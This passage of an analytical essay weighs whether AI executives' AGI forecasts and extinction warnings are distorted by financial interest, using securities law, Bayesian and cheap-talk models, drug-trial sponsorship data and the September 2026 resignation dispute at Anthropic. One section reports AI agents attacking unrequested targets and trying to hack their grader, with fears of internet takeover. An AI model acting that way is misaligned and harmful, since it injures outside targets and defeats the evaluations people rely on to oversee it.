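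This arrangement can be legitimate, since the chips are real and manufacturers have long lent customers the money to buy their products. It works well if outside customers eventually pay for what the AI company makes, but if they don't, the chipmaker loses both a buyer and its investment.

Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public. All seven sell chips, memory or computing services that AI companies need. Google alone is due to receive about $121 billion from Anthropic for cloud computing. But $26 billion is only about 3% of Anthropic's total commitments, so most of the money will have to come from elsewhere. In a similar arrangement, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

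The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned on 26 November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice last year's amount. It estimates their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank said these commitments could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down".

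The Bank's warning supports the critics' view that an enormous amount of money depends on what people expect from AI, but it doesn't show that AGI claims created those expectations. The Bank was writing about revenue, which AI companies could earn without building AGI. They could also build something close to AGI and fail to earn that revenue because competition keeps prices low.

### Interest, bad faith and belief

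*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, as saying that AI companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". It also reports that some academics see many of the companies' claims as a strategy to capture attention. A company can benefit from a claim without making it for that reason, and critics often infer a strategy from the interest too quickly.

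A leader who gains when people believe a claim has a financial interest in it, whether or not they believe it themselves. The size of the interest varies. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, but he has invested in nuclear power companies that would benefit from demand for data centres. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The remaining 20% is still a fortune, and the founders also keep their power, because a company they own has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

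Bad faith is a much more serious charge, because it means the leader doesn't believe the claim. The best evidence would be a private forecast that contradicts a public one. For example, a chief executive might promise AGI in two years but email a colleague to expect it in 20. None of the cases above includes such evidence.

People can also come to believe what benefits them financially. In an experiment that the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of participants negotiated over a lawsuit after a traffic accident. They all read the same evidence and could earn a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. Those who played the injured person still predicted larger awards than those who played the defendant. When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.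 Their stake in the outcome seems to have affected how they read the evidence, even though a biased prediction could lose them the bonus.

The same effect could easily influence an AI executive, but the participants in the experiment were students with a few dollars at stake, so the experiment can't show how strong it would be for an executive.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, gave Barfield the simpler explanation that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are "probably more likely" to join the companies that use them. In that case, they held the belief before they had a financial interest in it. Shane Legg fits this pattern fairly well. He made his 2011 forecast when DeepMind was still a small startup, and his estimate for "minimal AGI" was much the same long after Google had bought the company. He is an imperfect example, though, because a startup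 in 2011 also needed investors.

The right remedy depends on which of these problems is present. The threat of prosecution might stop a liar, but it would do little to change a sincere optimist. Replacing one optimistic founder with another would do nothing about the selection of optimists.

### What securities law catches

American law gives companies considerable freedom to make forecasts. Under a 1995 act, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what might prove it wrong. Even without warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

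This protection doesn't cover a company's first public offering, or forecasts by private companies that don't file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on it for the prospectus, though it can for many later statements. The protection also doesn't prevent the SEC from bringing its own case. The SEC doesn't vouch for a prospectus, and the cover of Anthropic's includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

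In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in an offering document can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is legal without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that wrote "we believe we will build AGI within two years" might be liable if it had done no serious analysis, or if it knew that its own researchers disagreed. This standard is close to the critics' complaint that AGI forecasts lack support, and it doesn't require proof of bad faith.

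Regulators have so far punished more ordinary exaggeration, which they call "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the SEC accused them of false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but it could not do this. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that people in the Philippines and elsewhere were making Nate's supposedly automatic purchases.

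These cases concern what a product could do at the time. No regulator appears to have punished anyone for predicting AGI too early. The closest comparison may be a lawsuit by Tesla shareholders over years of optimistic statements by the company and Musk about self-driving cars. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed it in 2024, partly because the law protected several of the statements as forecasts. The lack of penalties is therefore not evidence that AGI timelines are well founded.

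### What the sceptics have at stake

Sceptics can profit from their views too. Gary Marcus sells books and newsletter subscriptions. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published the book *The AI Con* in 2025. The AI Now Institute depends on grants, which may be easier to win if funders are worried about the power of AI companies. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry disclosed bets against the AI companies Nvidia and Palantir, and launched a paid newsletter in which he criticised the AI boom.

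Critics usually have far less money at stake. No critic's book will earn anything close to the $119.5 billion that Anthropic and its shareholders raised in November 2026. But a modest income can matter as much to a writer as a fortune does to a founder, and a reputation built on doubting AI is hard to give up.

Yann LeCun has had incentives both to promote large language models and to criticize them. In early 2025 he said that companies wouldn't reach human-level AI simply by making language models bigger, as Barfield reported. The remark was awkward for Meta, where he then worked, because it was spending billions of dollars on such models. He has since left to found a company that is developing an alternative, and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026. His opinion now helps him raise money, but he already held it when he worked at Meta.

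## Whether a financial interest discredits a claim

Yann LeCun's doubts about language models didn't become any less likely to be true when he founded a company that could profit from them. By the same reasoning, a forecast of AGI isn't false because the person making it sells AI. Yet most people would trust the forecast less for that reason, and the critics' fourth premise depends on their being right to do so. The argument goes roughly like this:

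1. A company leader says AGI is near.
2. The leader gains if people believe this.
3. The leader would therefore probably say it whether or not it was true.
4. So the fact that the leader says it gives listeners little reason to believe it.

It is tempting to add a fifth step and conclude that AGI isn't near. That would be a mistake, and a well-known one.

### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a belief because of where it came from. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. Her motive may be a reason to think less of her, but it doesn't show that she is wrong about gun control.

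Klement, a philosopher, points out that a belief isn't false just because it comes from an unreliable source. The source would have to be "anti-reliable", producing false beliefs much more often than true ones, and such sources are rare. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time.

A Magic 8 Ball that gave a random year for AGI would usually be wrong, because there are so many possible years. But if it gave 2027, someone who had expected AGI in 2035 should ignore the answer rather than move their estimate toward 2027 or away from it.

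In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, who invests in AI companies, was one of the few people to predict how far AI would soon advance in mathematics, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. Most of those researchers probably had far less money at stake than Schmidt, and their median forecast was wrong by nearly 30 years.

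### Testimony and argument

The critics can reasonably reply that they are judging testimony. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, a reference page on logic, explains that a liar's argument can be sound even though a liar's testimony deserves little credit. If a chief executive publishes data and reasons from it, anyone can check both. But if the executive only says "we are confident that AGI is two years away", listeners have to decide whether to take their word for it, so the executive's incentives matter.

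The Commission's file on von der Leyen's remark consisted of quotations from three company leaders, so the Commission was relying on testimony. Amodei's long essays, by contrast, contain many arguments, and a critic who dismisses them because he runs Anthropic commits the ad hominem fallacy. But even a sound argument can leave out inconvenient facts, so knowing the author's financial interest gives readers a reason to look for what is missing.

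Klement also describes a kind of reasoning that many people apply to AI without noticing. They see that the people who build AI expect AGI soon, decide that the best explanation is that the builders have seen something convincing, and conclude that AGI is probably near. This can be reasonable. A critic can answer it by offering another explanation for the builders' belief, such as their financial interest. Klement observes that such replies can look very much like the genetic fallacy, but they are legitimate because they only remove a reason to believe the claim.

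A speaker's motive matters less when there is strong independent evidence for the claim. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, discusses people who object to smoking bans because the Nazis introduced some. The objection fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. Nobody has comparable evidence for any particular AGI date, so listeners depend much more on the person predicting it.

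### What an interested claim is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Suppose a listener starts with a probability $p$ that AGI is near. A speaker would say so with probability $a$ if it were true and $b$ if it were false. After hearing the speaker say it, the listener should believe it with probability:

$$P = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

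LEAP's experts gave their "rapid" scenario a 23% chance, which can serve as an example starting figure even though that scenario isn't the same as AGI. If a company leader would say AGI is near in 95% of the worlds where it is and in 80% of the worlds where it isn't, hearing the leader say so raises the probability to 0.2185 / (0.2185 + 0.616), or about 26%. The same claim from a disinterested expert, who would make it in 70% of the worlds where it is true and 20% of those where it is false, raises the probability from 23% to about 51%.

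The table also includes a committed sceptic, who would seldom admit that AGI is near, and shows what the listener should believe if a given speaker *doesn't* make the claim.

| Speaker | Says AGI is near if it is | Says so if it isn't | Listener's figure after the claim | Listener's figure without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 95% | 80% | 26% | 7% |
| Disinterested expert | 70% | 20% | 51% | 10% |
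| Committed sceptic | 20% | 5% | 54% | 20% |

A company leader's claim that AGI is near is weak evidence, but it still raises the probability that AGI is near. It could lower that probability only if leaders were more likely to make the claim when it was false. This is possible, since a company without a working product may need bold promises more than a company with one, but a critic would have to show that it is true.

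The leader's silence is more informative. If a chief executive who is raising billions of dollars declined to say that AGI was near, the listener's figure should fall from 23% to 7%, further than it would if the expert declined. This is why people often give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest. American courts, for example, can admit some otherwise inadmissible second-hand statements if the absent speaker had so much to lose that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. LeCun's doubts deserved some of this extra weight while he worked at Meta, and deserve less now.

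The same rule applies to sceptics. When a writer who has built a career on doubting AI doubts it again, the figure should fall only from 23% to 20%. If the same writer conceded that AGI was near, it should rise to 54%, slightly higher than after the expert's claim.

Claims from several interested speakers aren't much stronger evidence than a claim from one. The three leaders in the Commission's file share similar incentives, read the same research and talk to each other, so the second and third claims should add less than the first. If they had formed their views independently, their combined claims would raise the estimate from 23% to about 33%.

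All the rates in the example are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 80%. If a leader would make the claim only 40% of the time when it was false, hearing it would raise the figure to about 41%. A critic who wants listeners to ignore company leaders has to show that they would say the same thing in nearly any circumstances. The leaders' disagreements count against this, and a listener can learn more from the date a leader gives than from the fact that the leader gives one. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years, according to Murphy and colleagues, while in December 2024 Elon Musk thought AI might surpass every individual human by the end of 2025.

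### Cheap talk

A listener who knows that a speaker exaggerates could try to subtract the exaggeration. This works until the speaker expects it and exaggerates more. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a biased speaker can still communicate. Their model is the standard account of cheap talk, economists' term for statements that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check.

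A simple version might involve a chief executive and a minister:

1. The chief executive knows how capable AI will be in five years, on a scale from 0 to 100. The minister doesn't, and considers every level equally likely.
2. The minister wants to prepare for the true level. The chief executive wants the minister to prepare for a level ten points higher, because that would bring the company more public money.
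3. If the minister believed exact figures, the chief executive would always add ten. The minister knows this, so exact figures are useless.
4. The chief executive can still credibly say "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30. The minister prepares for 15 after hearing "low" and for 65 after hearing "high", the middle of each range.
5. The chief executive has no reason to lie about the range. If the true level is 20, the chief executive would like the minister to prepare for 30, and 15 is closer to that than 65 is.

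With a bias of ten points, the chief executive can communicate at most two ranges. If the bias were only two points, there could be five ranges, and the minister would learn much more. If it were 25 points or more, the minister would learn nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the speaker reveals only a range, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides want more similar things.

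The "low" range in the example is also much narrower than the "high" one. The minister therefore learns more from a modest claim than from a bold one, which is another reason to take statements against interest seriously.

For AGI, the model suggests that a government should pay little attention to whether a chief executive says 2027 or 2028, but might still learn something from whether they say "a few years" or "several decades". Even that assumes the chief executive wants only somewhat more spending than the truth would justify. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts the model with the case of a job applicant who claims to be a good employee. Good and bad applicants would both say so, so the employer learns nothing. A founder who wants as much money as possible, whatever the truth about AGI, is in much the same position.

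But company leaders sometimes have reason not to exaggerate. They could be sued over a prospectus or lose investors' trust after missing several predicted dates, so their statements can be more truthful.

### What medicine has measured

Nobody seems to have measured how much financial interests distort forecasts of AGI, but researchers have studied a similar problem in medicine since the mid-1990s. Companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs and devices, and researchers can compare these with trials paid for by other funders.

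Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that made such comparisons in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Cochrane is an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues reported three main ratios, each comparing company-sponsored studies with the rest:

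| What the review compared | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the results favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| How often the overall conclusions favoured it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| How often the conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60% of independent studies found that a drug worked, for example, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of company-sponsored studies did. The sponsored studies weren't noticeably worse by the usual checks on method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Checking only for sloppy methods would have missed the difference in results.

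Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways that sponsors can influence a study, including its research questions, the results it omits and the "spin" in its conclusions. For instance, a company might compare its new drug with a weak dose of an old one. A doctor could then overrate the new drug even if every number in the published paper were accurate.

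The first two ratios could also arise because companies want to spend their money on products that will succeed, and so may sponsor trials of better drugs. The third ratio is harder to explain this way, because a better drug would improve both a study's results and its conclusions without making them disagree. But it is also the least certain, since it is based on only six papers and its interval nearly reaches 1. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called the findings "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own ratings of the evidence, which were moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

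Newer research has found a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone, compared with 80% of trials they funded jointly with others.

The medical evidence is a good reason to suspect that money affects what AI companies publish about their models. A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, the settings and the results to highlight, much as a drug company does. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading the documents that accompany new models as advertising aimed at customers and investors, while accepting that not everything in them is false. The Cochrane figures support that attitude. A ratio of 1.27 is a reason to be careful with sponsored research, but not to reject all of it.

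Findings about sponsored drug trials are a much poorer guide to forecasts. A trial has a protocol, patients and measured outcomes, which limit how far a sponsor can stretch the conclusions. A chief executive's predicted date for AGI usually has none of these, so the bias could easily be larger. The LEAP survey is the closest thing to a comparison of sponsored and independent forecasts, and its results are more surprising.

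### Three explanations for short timelines

The AI company staff on LEAP's panel did not expect faster progress than the academics did. This counts against the idea that working for an AI company distorts people's forecasts in the way that sponsorship seems to distort drug trials. When Murphy and colleagues compared the panel's professional groups in pairs, only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would have produced about 20.

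The groups were fairly small, so the survey could have missed modest differences, but probably not a gap as large as the one between the panel and the company leaders. In January 2025 Amodei expected that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".

At least three explanations fit this pattern, and they have very different consequences for how far to trust the leaders.

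| Explanation | Why leaders would differ from staff | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Leaders have to raise the money, and nobody raises money by answering a survey | Forecasts that shorten before funding rounds, or lengthen once the speaker has nothing to sell |
| Selection of believers | Investors prefer the most confident founders | Equally short forecasts from before the speaker had a stake |
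| Private knowledge | Leaders know most about unreleased models and future plans | Outsiders who gain access move towards the leaders' dates, and the leaders' forecasts prove more accurate |

The self-interest explanation fits the survey particularly well. LEAP pays its experts the same fee whatever they predict and gives prizes for accuracy, so an employee with valuable shares gains nothing by exaggerating there. Hassabis's longer forecast in 2025 fits too, because Google can pay for much of its AI work from its advertising business and has less need to impress outside investors than a startup does. But by October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, and that change is hard to attribute to a sudden need for money.

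Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh offered selection as an explanation, suggesting that optimists are more likely to join AI companies. That should make ordinary staff unusually optimistic too, but LEAP found no sign that they are. Selection is a better explanation for founders' optimism, because investors choose founders partly for their confidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't think this was a reason to dismiss the leaders. Barfield quotes him as saying that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, "we'd put some time into planning for it".

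Private knowledge should make company leaders' forecasts more accurate than everyone else's, but two recent tallies seem to disagree about whether they are. Todd finds that over the past 18 months, superforecasters and AI experts mostly expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. In Todd's view, a listener would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts only one success among five settled forecasts. The successful forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

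The difference is mostly in the method. The website collects the "loudest" predictions and counts anything that misses its deadline as a failure, so a forecast that comes true three months late scores the same as one that never does. Todd looks at how large the errors were, which is more useful to someone making plans. But Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the hype, so he had some interest in finding it justified. He does report his own failures, including a 7% estimate for an advance in mathematics that happened within the deadline.

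The leaders' record of being roughly right but a little early is what one would expect from well-informed people who are also optimistic or have something to sell. If they were simply saying whatever raised the most money, their forecasts should have had little connection with what happened.

### What insiders can see

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that outsiders give AI insiders far too much credit, and that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators on AI. Ball doesn't accuse them of cynicism and accepts that many believe what they say. One of Ball's examples is Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 with a public warning about AI. When CNN asked Coxon to explain the danger, he cited an incident that had already been in the news. Ball comments that this required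 no "inside knowledge" and that anyone could have told the same story.

Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect a month later, challenges the assumption that the people who make a technology must "know best". Ball argues that technology companies have spent years promoting the idea that their founders are geniuses whose work nobody else can understand, and that the founders now believe it themselves. If so, the founders' sincerity does not protect them from error and may make it worse.

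Ball is right that expertise has limits. Someone who knows how to train a model doesn't necessarily know how long a clinical trial takes. Ball reports that Hassabis's forecast of an end to all disease within a decade or so dismays people who develop drugs. Forecasts of AGI often include guesses about law, business and science, on which an AI engineer has no special authority.

The claim that insiders are less reliable than outsiders about AI itself is harder to accept. Ball would need to compare the two groups to support it, and the available comparisons don't favour the outsiders. Industry staff made much the same forecasts as academics in LEAP, and the academics who expected AI to struggle with mathematics until the 2050s were much further off than any company leader. Coxon's answer on television shows only that he offered no private evidence then, and people who have worked at AI companies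 often can't discuss what they saw there.

The obvious reply to Ball is that insiders see models months before the public does. METR, an outside group, had an unusual chance to find out whether this matters. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes eleven weeks in which METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data on both released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but didn't pay METR to do it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

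METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on clearly defined tasks, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

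METR's report changed some outsiders' minds. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had a model of how AI would speed up AI research. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be accelerating progress as much as METR's estimates implied. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write that they all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

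This is the best evidence so far that insiders know something useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's findings match what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, so their claims about their own progress were apparently not just salesmanship. But it doesn't vindicate the leaders' older forecasts. METR measured the acceleration against a period that ended in October 2025, so Amodei can't have been relying on that acceleration in January 2025, when he predicted superhuman AI. Lifland and colleagues also expected very fast progress before they read the report, and a more sceptical group might have changed its forecast much less.

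Most people still can't check the evidence themselves. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but it means the public must again rely on testimony, this time METR's. METR has no shares to sell, so it is closer to the disinterested expert in the earlier example than to the company leader. But it isn't entirely neutral, since an organisation that evaluates dangerous AI becomes more important if AI turns out to be dangerous.

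A company's interest doesn't always favour the boldest claim. During the same visit, METR reviewed what Anthropic had published about the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A chief executive might want investors to believe that AI research is about to accelerate, and regulators to believe that it hasn't accelerated enough to need new precautions. Automatically discounting every bold claim from the company would have been the wrong correction here.

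## Whether warnings of danger are also promotion

Many critics of AI companies regard warnings about human extinction as advertising too, because only an extraordinarily capable machine could kill everyone. A company that warns people about its own product usually risks losing sales, which gives listeners good reason to believe it. If the critics are right, that reason doesn't apply to extinction warnings, and a chief executive who predicts catastrophe deserves no more trust than one who predicts a cure for every disease.

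### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), an essay about people who criticise technology for a living, such as academics and journalists. He complained that many of them accept a company's inflated claims about what its product can do and disagree only about whether that is wonderful or terrible.

Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta benefits when investors believe that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" therefore repeats the company's sales pitch. If the advertisements work only moderately well, the critic has helped Meta and misinformed everyone else.

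Vinsel also thinks hype wastes critics' time. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises his 2024 complaint that researchers who publicly denounce technology's harms often go on to study the latest "emerging" product, which hardly anyone uses yet.

Criti-hype has since acquired a second meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, describes it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that people in the industry use to promote the power of their technology. Jones is accusing insiders of promoting themselves, whereas the critics Vinsel described could spread hype without gaining from it.

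Under either meaning, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the technology can do, so a critic has to show the exaggeration before using the label. Jones doesn't do this consistently, first saying there is no evidence for the extinction warnings, then calling the existential threat "very real" and mentioning AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure.

### What a company could gain from frightening people

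Critics usually attribute these warnings to one of three motives: advertising, distraction or keeping out rivals. The advertising theory is that customers who hear that AI could outwit humanity will assume it can do routine work such as processing invoices.

Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about an enormous harm that might come later so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the makers of AI look like the only people who can control it. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with the method of American cigarette executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

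The theory about rivals is called regulatory capture, which means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. If a new law required safety tests costing $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them at its third-quarter revenue rate, while a competitor with revenue of $200 million would spend a quarter.

These theories don't fit together very well. A company that wants to distract legislators hopes for fewer laws, while one that wants to burden its rivals hopes for more. Kayser-Bril partly reconciles them by suggesting that companies prefer vague rules about the future to strict rules about the present. That could explain why a company praises voluntary commitments, but not why it would ask for expensive legal duties that start now.

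Kayser-Bril's main example is also weak. In March 2023 Elon Musk and some other executives signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Kayser-Bril points out that none of them paused. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't sign the letter, so it is little evidence of their motives. Two months later they did sign a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

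### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people often toned it down for the press. The post had 24 million views within about two days.

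Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes Coxon's argument as narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he didn't call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

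Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligence. This is hard to see as advertising, since few customers or investors want to hear that a company has no plan for its most serious problem.

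Others soon agreed with Coxon, including Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

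His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had warned of such risks for years "even when this gets us accused of hype". Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies were joining the call for a slowdown.

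*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is the most persuasive critical reply, partly because it doesn't accuse Amodei of lying. Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way.

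Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. Karpf argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

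METR's visit to Anthropic partly supports both men. METR's staff were willing to disagree with Anthropic, but Anthropic decided which of their findings to withhold from the public.

SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a briefing for journalists on 18 September, where three Spanish AI researchers discussed the warnings. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the AI institute of Spain's national research council, saw marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility in the warnings. He argued that companies describe models in human terms to make them seem autonomous and powerful, which exaggerates the technology to investors and customers.

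Amodei uses such language in his essay when he describes the OpenAI agents as having acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". But the incident would still be alarming if it were described without any human terms, as a set of programs that attacked computers outside their task. López de Mántaras's criticism applies to how companies tell the story and leaves open whether the danger is real.

Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, saw no current basis for claiming that an existential risk was close. He worried about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation, and compared AI companies to carmakers that keep increasing engine power while nobody improves the roads. He also said that universities could no longer keep up with the most advanced AI because they lacked investment, and that the companies were too secretive. If so, academics have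 little chance to check the companies' alarming claims, but also less information to rule them out.

### Are outsiders just as worried?

The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) answered the cynics on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He calls all three theories about the companies' motives "clearly false". He argues that unaffiliated experts are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

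Alexander's main evidence about unaffiliated experts is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, by Katja Grace and colleagues. According to Alexander, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

If more than half of the respondents gave at least 10%, the median was at least 10%, which is higher than the main result from a year earlier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same basic question in the 2023 edition of the survey produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

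One version of the question in 2023 did have a median of 10%. It covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, but respondents who saw the narrower question gave the higher answer. Alexander's figure may reflect a real increase in worry or the choice of question. Either way, the exact percentages don't deserve much trust.

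The survey is better evidence that the worry isn't confined to companies. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to explain the method, reports that in 2023 researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%. The survey team wrote to about 20,000 published researchers, didn't mention risk in the invitation and received answers from 15%. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but respondents who had given the subject little thought also gave a median of 5%.

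That last result suggests that a few enthusiasts didn't produce the figure, but people who have barely thought about a question may repeat what they have heard, including from company leaders. The 2016 edition found the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome as the 2023 edition. It came five years before Anthropic existed and six before ChatGPT, so company publicity about chatbots can't have caused its result.

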